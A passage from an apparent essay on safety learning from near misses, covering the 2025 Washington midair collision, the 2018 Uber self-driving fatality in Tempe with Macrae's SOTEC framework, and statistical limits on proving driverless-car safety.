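The first set of radar data covers 944,179 take-offs and landings by commercial aircraft. About one in 62 involved an encounter within the wider limits, and about one in 11,000 involved a very close one. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legitimate because a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it. The radar data do not distinguish these from cases where the pilot was looking at the wrong aircraft, but some of the written reports include this kind of detail. One pilot landing on runway 33 told NASA that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024 another pilot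 described flying about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and wrote, "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic".

Analysts calculated most of the radar totals only after the accident. The FAA already had the tracks but had not used the second set to count close encounters or to check whether helicopters stayed below their altitude limits. When analysts checked, they found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the limit at some point.

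### Why it did not lead to action

Each organisation involved held part of the evidence. The Army had no near-miss reports from the Washington area and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data. Defence Department policy required this monitoring, but nobody had funded it. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, studied its own pilots' reports and collision alarms but did not have the FAA's radar data. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned of these alarms.

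The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of these sources, so fragmentation does not explain its failure. Its computer system for picking out risky encounters from radar data flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. In 2022 the FAA also introduced a process for finding patterns across many encounters, but suspended it for revision after three months. The FAA's acting head told senators that the agency had investigated every close call but missed the trend, according to the West Kentucky Star's *FAA admits it must do better*.

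A yearly review of the helicopter chart might have caught the problem without any encounter data. FAA rules required one, but the agency could not produce documents showing that it had ever reviewed the Washington chart. A reviewer could have calculated the 75-foot gap at any time from the position of the route and the normal angle of descent.

Some of the airport's controllers had recognised the danger. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and controllers formed a working group that proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled getting no formal answer, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find any documents on the request. The group later used the FAA's radar-based warnings to identify three danger areas, including the one where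 the 2025 collision took place. It asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, because under its charting rules hotspots were for aircraft on the ground.

Moving Route 4 would have had drawbacks for police, medical and military flights, and the working group had no authority to weigh these against the danger. But printing a warning on a chart would have had almost no drawbacks. As with TWA's letter in 1970, people with local knowledge had told the FAA about a specific hazard, and the decision lay with officials who did not face the hazard themselves.

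Frequent false alarms made it harder to recognise a real emergency. The tower's conflict alert warns controllers when aircraft may come too close. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. She also cites a study of 607 alerts at 22 facilities, in which controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts near airports. Many of these situations had resolved themselves. At Washington, the alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half-hour before the collision, although a single alert could last through several transmissions. Every alert looked and sounded the same, however serious the conflict.

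It is less clear how much false alarms mattered on the night. The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, once he had finished another exchange. His mistake was to ask the helicopter crew a question instead of warning both crews and telling them which way to turn.

The jet's collision-avoidance system first warned the pilots of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. Normally it would then have told them to climb or descend, but to avoid false alarms, its designers had blocked these instructions below 900 feet, where normal flying would often trigger them. In simulations with a newer system, allowing the instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

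The same altitude limit left a gap in the safety data. Analysts in the shared programme had noticed these instructions clustered near two of Washington's bridges, but saw none closer to the runways, because the system did not issue them there. It still gave the milder traffic warnings at low altitude, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them. A lack of recorded alarms near runway 33 could therefore have looked reassuring.

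More data of the same kind would have made little difference, because the FAA already had enough to identify the danger. To do so, it would have had to count the encounters in its records, look at where they happened and listen to its controllers. Recordings from Army helicopters could have helped, because they might have shown the Army how often its crews flew too high.

### Evidence of danger and of safety

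Someone looking at the radar data in December 2024 could have concluded instead that the pilots were good at avoiding each other, because helicopters and airliners had come within a mile of each other more than 15,000 times and had never collided.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations learn from rare events. They argued that a near miss is evidence of both danger and safety. A near collision between two aircraft shows how close a disaster can be, but also that the pilots, the procedures or the equipment can prevent one. The nuclear near misses that Sagan studied can be interpreted in the same two ways.

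A run of good outcomes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose each of the 85 very close encounters had carried an independent 3% chance of collision. The chance of getting through all 85 without a collision would still have been about one in 13. A 3% risk per encounter would be intolerable, but the record of those encounters could not confidently rule it out.

March and colleagues described two ways to learn more from so little experience. The first is to study each event in greater depth, by recording more details and collecting interpretations from people who saw it differently. After the 2013 near miss, this could have meant bringing together the controller, both crews and the people who drew the helicopter chart. The second is to treat events that almost happened, or could have happened, as additional experience. An analyst could have imagined the same encounter at night, with the helicopter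 80 feet too high and its crew watching another aeroplane.

Both methods have weaknesses. People with different interests may read the same event differently, and nobody can check an imagined accident against a real outcome. March and colleagues accepted that such methods do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. Still, the second method suits a place like Washington, where an organisation cannot wait for more collisions to learn from.

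How people see a near miss also affects what they do next. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin on how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes. The researchers found that people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect.

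### Which near misses airlines learn from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for this pattern in the safety records of 64 US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They tested whether an airline's safety improved after accidents and after different kinds of near miss. They compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result.

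Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses with obvious signs of serious danger, but not after those that seemed harmless. Peter Madsen said in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that apparently benign ones "might be slipping through the cracks".

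But near misses that look harmless are common. Madsen told Newswise that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. No airline could investigate all of these errors thoroughly, and most of them would probably teach it nothing new. Some of what looks like complacency in the study may be a sensible use of limited time. The study also cannot show that airlines would have had fewer accidents if they had put more effort into the events they ignored.

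The history of Route 4 only partly fits the finding. The frightening encounter of 2013 prompted controllers to look for a solution, while thousands of less frightening ones prompted no comparable response. But airlines in the study could learn from a near miss by changing their own procedures, whereas the Washington controllers needed another group's approval to change the route.

### Whether small events predict large ones

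Many safety programmes assume that reducing minor events will also reduce disasters. The idea owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked for an insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 similar ones causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw the ratio as a pyramid, with the major injury at the top.

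Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original records are missing. A more basic problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that safety was improving. The explosion happened after a tower was overfilled with fuel, which measures against falls and cuts do little to prevent.

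Heinrich's defenders can point out that he was comparing similar accidents with different outcomes. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or break a hip, and cleaning up the oil prevents both. This is a reasonable argument for removing a shared cause, even if the proportions are not 300 to 29 to 1 or differ between workplaces.

The Washington figures support this narrower version. Close encounters on Route 4 had much in common with the collision, including the low route, the reliance on pilots' eyesight and the helicopters above their altitude limit. They were precursors in a way that a cut finger at a refinery is not a precursor of an explosion. But the airport's overall rate of collision-avoidance instructions was below the national average. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Washington received 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally,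 and the airport ranked 114th of 257. Anyone using this rate to choose which airport to inspect first would have had little reason to pick Washington.

The rate was misleading because it covered all kinds of traffic conflict but left out those at the lowest altitudes. A map of close encounters with helicopters was more useful. It showed a cluster where the aircraft later collided, and others north and south of the airport, on the approaches to other runways. Before the accident, the FAA could have used the map to see where to look, but not to predict in which cluster a collision would happen, or when. Knowing where to look would have been enough to decide whether to move a helicopter route.

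### What the FAA has changed

In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It had also begun to search for similar dangers elsewhere. AIN's *In Wake of Crash, FAA Looking at Mixed Traffic at Multiple Airports* (2025) reports that the agency's acting head told the Senate it was using machine learning on tens of millions of data points and looking at ten "hot spots" first. He also said, in remarks quoted by FlightGlobal, that the software scans written incident reports for recurring themes.

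The FAA has also changed what it counts. Its *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* defines "proximity events" as encounters with a raised risk of collision, even if everyone followed the rules. Under this definition, a reviewer could no longer dismiss an encounter just because the pilots had agreed to visual separation. Around Las Vegas, the FAA had controllers direct helicopters more closely and issue more warnings, and proximity events fell by 30% in three weeks. That is a short period, and the risk of collision may not have fallen in proportion.

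Near Los Angeles, aircraft using Van Nuys airport were setting off alarms in airliners landing at neighbouring Burbank. The FAA tried lowering the Van Nuys traffic by 200 feet, saw fewer alarms in preliminary data and made the change permanent in January 2026, according to its *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*. This did not satisfy Homendy, whom Amelia Walsh quotes in *NTSB Warns Of Midair Collision Risk At Burbank Airport* as asking why nobody was listening to the people "raising red flags" there. On 2 March 2026 a helicopter had to turn away from an aeroplane landing at Burbank. The FAA cited this when it suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes around busy airports that month. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart where helicopters cross arrival and departure paths. The agency had identified Burbank as a problem a year earlier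 but had continued to rely there on visual separation, the method that failed at Washington.

The FAA's first national analysis of helicopter routes, in April 2025, left out Washington, which was to have its own review. The agency later said it had completed an in-depth analysis there, but it had not given the analysis to the NTSB by the time of the final accident report. It also audited its helicopter charts nationwide and set itself a deadline of 29 October 2026 for updating them.

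The NTSB wants the FAA to go further by adopting an objective definition of a close encounter, publishing a database of where they happen and promptly notifying everyone involved. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes sections on close encounters, notification and an annual review of the helicopter chart. Publishing more data could conflict with the confidentiality that encourages people to report. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that Warren Randolph, the NTSB's chief data officer, said in November 2026 that sharing depended on trust and protection from enforcement. But the FAA could build much of the proposed database from radar tracks, which it collects without relying on pilots' reports.

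## Uber's 2018 test-car death and the recurring sources of failure

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Airlines had decades of accidents to learn from in 1974 and 2025, but Uber had set up its self-driving unit only in 2015. The 18 months of crash records it gave investigators showed no earlier collision with a pedestrian. However, its staff already knew about several of the weaknesses that led to Herzberg's death.

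### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to show how the software interpreted Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 mph. Radar detected her first, and the later detections came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

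| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere | Drove on |
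| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to identify that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and relied on assumptions about the new type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian outside a marked crossing would cross. It would have had to track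 her as a pedestrian for long enough to calculate her direction.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed the software to. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for such emergencies because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

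The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian system. But in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority, so it could leave the Volvo system on.

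The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Police estimated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at a normal pace.

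### Uber's decisions and what it already knew

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. The company told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). An operator working alone sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice an operator watching television.

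Each car also had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong, so nobody can calculate the rate of violations. But 18 cases from infrequent checks were a good reason to check more often. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

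Uber could also have learned of the risk from published research. Psychologists had found over several decades that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and that they become less attentive as it gets more reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. In 2017 the NTSB had cited inattention and overreliance on automation in its report on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida.

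Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included a closed course with motorised dummies. Yet the engineers' software made no allowance for someone who intended to cross the road outside a crossing. As with the Mars Polar Lander, different people had the relevant facts, and nobody put them together and acted on them.

Crash statistics would not have pointed to this danger. Of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, mostly from behind. The previous ten years of records for that stretch of road showed no injuries to pedestrians. Anyone setting priorities from these figures would probably have worked on rear-end collisions. A visit to the site would have been more useful, because the wide strip between the carriageways had decorative brickwork that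 looked like a path, next to signs telling people not to cross. After Herzberg's death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

Uber had no safety management system, which is a set of routines for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It also had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations acted as safety manager but had no background in safety management. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside, whereas California required a permit and crash reports. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, writes that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked the company's licences. Federal regulators invited companies to assess their own safety but did not require these assessments or evaluate the ones they received.

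Macrae also cites press reports that Uber's managers focused on increasing the miles its cars drove themselves, a figure the industry and media followed closely. According to these reports, the mileage target influenced the decision to use one operator per car. Uber later acknowledged that counting miles could create "perverse incentives".

### How Macrae built SOTEC

Macrae wanted to know which features of the accident might recur in other AI systems. He collected 48 public reports: 18 documents from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press articles, many of which relied on sources inside the company. He used qualitative coding, labelling every detail that seemed relevant to the crash and grouping similar labels under broader concepts. He kept going back to the reports until the concepts accounted for all the failures described in them. He then refined the concepts by comparing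 them with existing theories of accidents, including those of Perrow, Turner and Vaughan.

Macrae identified 24 patterns of failure and grouped them under the five sources of risk that give SOTEC its name. Car logs and official documents support most of the technological patterns, but several of the epistemic and cultural ones depend on journalists' accounts of disputes within Uber. Macrae describes the framework as provisional.

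### The five sources of risk

Structural risks arise from the way parts of a system depend on one another. One pattern is the *disruption amplifier*, a feature that lets a small problem grow into a serious one, such as the one-second delay during which the car covered most of the remaining distance. Another is the *vigilance dependency*, a function that is safe only if a person pays constant attention. Macrae also describes *test permeabilities*, where new versions of a system reach the public with few checks. Uber could put new software on public roads without first requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests.

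The second group of patterns covers organisations' failures to catch errors. The missing safety management system was a *governance gap*. The change from two operators to one was *supervisory degradation*, meaning that the company weakened its arrangements for watching an automated system. The operator also faced *invisible automation*, where people cannot tell what a system is doing, because she had no way of knowing that the car had detected an emergency and was waiting.

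The technological patterns include *hazard masking*, in which a design feature accidentally hides a danger, as when the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. *Autonomy reliance* means depending on the advanced system alone when a simpler one could act as a backup. Uber's cars had such a backup in Volvo's automatic braking, but it was off. A *capability constraint* limits a safety function for the sake of something else, such as a smoother ride.

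The epistemic patterns concern what an organisation knows about its own system. The first is *learning lag*, in which a company's operations produce surprises faster than its staff can study them. Before the crash, one Uber car reportedly drove onto a pavement and another nearly hit a car in the next lane. Nobody reviewed either event for several days, until an experienced manager followed up on them and warned that the fleet was too large for its incident reviewers to keep up with.

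A company can also neglect experience it already has, which Macrae calls *insensitivity to experience*. His example is the jaywalkers that operators kept encountering. More reviewers might not have solved this problem, because the information was already in the training course and somebody still had to recognise that it mattered to the software.

*Simulatory inattention* means making little use of simulation. Uber reportedly paid its simulation engineers less than their colleagues, and its simulator did not always work with its driving software. After the crash, Uber simulated Herzberg's crossing with a newer version of the software, which began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber had already thought of this scenario before the crash, since it was training operators with dummies that crossed the road.

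The last epistemic pattern discussed here is *competitive secrecy*, a reluctance to share safety data that might reveal commercial information or make a product look bad. It can happen within a company as well as between rivals. A few days before the crash, the manager who had followed up on the two incidents recommended giving more employees access to Uber's incident database. Other employees said the company had discouraged them from asking for data about weaknesses.

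Cultural risks come from shared beliefs and priorities. *Performative production* is work directed at a public measure that is a poor guide to quality, such as miles driven. *Existential pressure* is the fear that a company will fail unless it reaches the market quickly. In 2016 Uber's chief executive said that if the company was not among the first with self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". *Concern quashing* discourages people from reporting dangers. Uber's staff had no authority to stop the test cars if they thought them unsafe, although other developers reportedly gave their staff this power.

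These sources can reinforce one another. In late 2017 the heads of the self-driving unit feared that Uber's new chief executive might close it, and they were preparing a test drive to impress him. According to press reports that Macrae cites, they set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers removed the software's ability to brake in some emergencies. Uber had just halved the number of people monitoring the car. If these reports are right, a cultural pressure led to a technological limit, which made the car depend more on the operator's attention, a structural weakness.

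The motive is the least certain part of this account. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because of false alarms, and braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. Uber had also stopped carrying members of the public in its test cars that November, so their comfort was not an immediate concern. The timing suggests that the comfort target affected the braking decision, but either safety or comfort could have led engineers to the same design.

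### Matching the pace of use to the capacity to learn

Macrae concludes that "operational activity should be scaled to epistemic capacity", meaning that a company should not use a system faster than it can study and understand the surprises the system produces. He quotes the advice the concerned manager gave Uber shortly before the crash: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

Suppose a fleet produces 50 surprising events a day and its reviewers can study 40. After 30 days, 300 events are waiting, and the newest will wait more than a week. If the company doubles the fleet without hiring more reviewers, the fleet produces 100 events a day, and after 30 days the backlog is 1,800 events and the wait is 45 days. Until reviewers reach those events, the cars keep driving with any faults the events could reveal.

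A smaller fleet would also be slower to find hazards that nobody has thought of, because developers have to drive a lot to encounter rare ones. But a company learns from a mile of driving only if somebody examines what happened, and it can get some of the experience from simulation or a closed track without endangering the public. Driving more was an especially poor way for Uber to find out about jaywalkers, because its cars had already covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

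The capacity to learn is harder to measure. Macrae calls for better ways of assessing it but does not set a threshold. The size of a company's backlog is an unreliable measure because reviewers can clear a backlog without learning much, as FAA staff did with the flagged encounters around Washington's airport. A better measure might be the time between a surprising event and a decision about whether to change the system. By that measure, Uber was slow to deal with jaywalking even though it had plenty of reports.

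The rule is also hard to follow for a company that believes it is in a race. Uber stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash and resumed nine months later. By late 2019 it was still limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It expected to take four to five years to introduce a full safety management system. This pace would have been difficult to defend inside the company in 2017, when its managers thought being late could put Uber out of business. A regulator could reduce the pressure to move fast by requiring all competitors to show evidence of learning before they expand.

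### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The order in which a report lists causes influences whom readers hold responsible.

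*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Uber crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it. Elish's first detailed example is Three Mile Island, where newspapers blamed human error even though the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, which the operators needed to know.

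Uber's operator had better information and more control. She could have stopped the car at any time, and had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds. She knew that phones were against the rules. She told investigators she had been looking at Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Her phone had started streaming the programme before the car reached a public road, so she had not simply lost concentration during a dull drive. The public was probably right to hold her responsible for her part in the accident.

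Elish's idea applies better to the job Uber had designed. The company relied mainly on continuous human attention for protection in an emergency, but it removed the second person, rarely checked the cameras and gave no warning during the one-second delay. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it is typical, dismissing this operator would have left the same danger in place with the next one, just as replacing one controller would not have fixed the approach to Dulles in 1974. The 18 earlier phone violations support this view.

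Complacency does not explain everything, however. People are thought to become complacent when a machine rarely fails, but Uber's cars needed human intervention once every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, according to press reports that Macrae cites. Such frequent interventions should have kept operators alert. But some routes may have needed fewer interventions than the average, and this operator had completed the Tempe loop 73 times in self-driving mode. On her last trip, she had needed to take over only once, about 19 minutes before the car hit Herzberg.

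*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) distinguishes causing an outcome from deserving blame for it. An engineer who followed good practice may have written code that contributed to a death and still not be blameworthy. The paper also discusses "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people have made small decisions. For example, it is unclear who should answer for the combination of the delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the single operator, since each had its own justification. The paper proposes recording in advance who is responsible for reducing each risk, as part of the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. This record would help investigators and might also show a company, before any harm occurs, that nobody is responsible for a risk.

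### Whether SOTEC predicts failures or sorts them

Macrae derived SOTEC from a single accident, the Uber crash, after he knew how it had ended, so the patterns would be expected to fit it. He also coded the reports with earlier accident theories in mind, which made him more likely to find what those theories describe. He does not report having a second person code the same material to check whether they would arrive at similar categories.

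The 24 patterns also overlap. The one-second delay is an example of four patterns, under three different sources of risk, and the cut to one operator contributes to three patterns. A manager who counted the patterns a company showed could therefore count one bad decision several times.

Macrae also had no comparison group of developers with the same weaknesses but no deaths, so Perrow's complaint about accident investigations applies here. Many young technology companies keep secrets, fear their competitors and have few safety specialists. If most of them never seriously injure anyone, these weaknesses are poor warning signs on their own, although they may still be dangerous when combined with a disabled brake and an unsupervised operator.

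Macrae gives short examples from other fields. He suggests that *failure cascades*, in which one fault sets off others too fast for anyone to intervene, may help explain the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading caused a trillion-dollar fall in American share prices that lasted about 36 minutes. He also suggests that insensitivity to experience may explain two fatal accidents, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went under the side of a lorry in nearly the same way. These examples show that the categories can describe other failures, but he chose them because they seemed to fit, so they are weak evidence that people using the framework would have identified the danger beforehand.

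Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From Rigid Orderliness to Barely Controlled Chaos*, used SOTEC before any accident had happened. Aviation currently limits AI to tasks that do not affect safety and bans machine learning in flight operations, but regulators plan to allow more. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed experts in aviation safety and AI about what could go wrong if airlines, manufacturers and air traffic services used more AI. They then compiled a preliminary set of risks in all five of Macrae's categories.

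They also found that the same technology would enter two different safety regimes. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines rely on certification and compliance with fixed rules. Air traffic management depends more on judgement under time pressure, and one interviewee called it "barely controlled chaos". A *governance gap* could therefore mean a missing certification standard in an aircraft factory, or a failure to notice how controllers in a tower had adapted to a new tool. SOTEC can help people identify questions in both places, but answering them requires knowledge of the work. Since aviation has barely begun to use AI in this way, nobody can yet check the experts' list against actual failures.

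Macrae's article appeared before companies began to widely use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and limited human direction. Some of his patterns apply easily to agents. Relying on an employee to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day is a vigilance dependency, and letting a supplier's update go straight into a customer's live system is a test permeability. Other patterns are harder to apply because the Uber car hit a pedestrian, whereas an agent might misread an email, delete a file or pay the wrong account. Recognising a pattern in an office does not show how often it leads to harm there.

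Older methods of hazard analysis have limits too. A bow-tie analysis is a diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards drawn between them. Ryan Conmy and colleagues concluded that a standard bow-tie analysis would have missed several of the roles and causes that investigators found in the Uber crash. Such methods concentrate on technical faults and seldom cover the people whose decisions contribute to those faults. SOTEC would direct an analyst to some of those people. This comparison also starts from a known accident, so it shows which causes the bow-tie method would have missed, but not how many false leads a broader method would produce.

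Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". An inspector visiting Uber in early March 2018 could have found the disabled brakes, the unwatched cameras and the lone operators, and concluded that the company should stop or slow its tests. That would have been enough to prevent the crash. Without testing how the software handled a woman with a bicycle, the inspector would have found it much harder to predict that it would keep reclassifying her.

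To test whether SOTEC can predict incidents, researchers would have to assess a group of companies before anything went wrong, record which patterns each one had, and compare their later incidents relative to how much they used their systems. Serious accidents are too rare for this to work quickly, so the comparison would depend on near misses that all the companies defined and reported in the same way. Macrae gives self-driving car developers' reluctance to share detailed data as an example of competitive secrecy, and that reluctance would make such a study difficult.

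## Driverless taxis: what millions of miles can and cannot show

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in American cities with nobody at the wheel, unlike Uber's test car in 2018, which still relied on a human operator. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Unlike most organisations that use AI, Waymo publishes how far its cars drive as well as how often they crash, so anyone can calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

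### What a clean record proves

A record with no accidents does not show that the risk is zero, but it does limit how high the risk can plausibly be. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of completing a single mile safely is 1 − p, and the chance of completing n miles safely is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

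(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the event rate after n miles without an event is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, n miles would pass without an event less than one time in 20. The true rate may also be far lower.

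Surgeons use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the study. The 12% limit corresponds to a study of only about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique on the basis of one such study.

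*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule can exaggerate risks when people add them up. Suppose a hospital has seen neither of two complications in 300 operations. The limit is 1% for each complication, and it is also 1% for the risk of either, because all 300 operations were free of both. Adding the two separate limits would give 2%.

### How many miles it takes

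In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to driverless cars. It started from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the national one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

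If there has been one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74, because the upper limit is now the rate at which one death or fewer would happen only 5% of the time. The table extends the RAND example to cases with a few deaths.

| Deaths so far | Number that replaces the 3 | Upper limit after 275 million miles (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
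| 0 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.73 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.29 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.82 | 711 million |

One death in 275 million miles is a rate of 0.36 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. But the upper limit of that estimate is well above the human rate, because a fleet more dangerous than human drivers could still have had only one death by luck.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet with some deaths would have to drive to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. If its true rate were 20% lower, it would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing this, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for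 records with zero to ten fatal crashes. This is a fair criticism of applying the formulas to small counts, but Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only where they expect more than 30 events, and their figure of 275 million miles does not depend on it.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 161 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on that rate. Waymo has driven further than that and reports a much larger improvement.

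### How Waymo compares its cars with people

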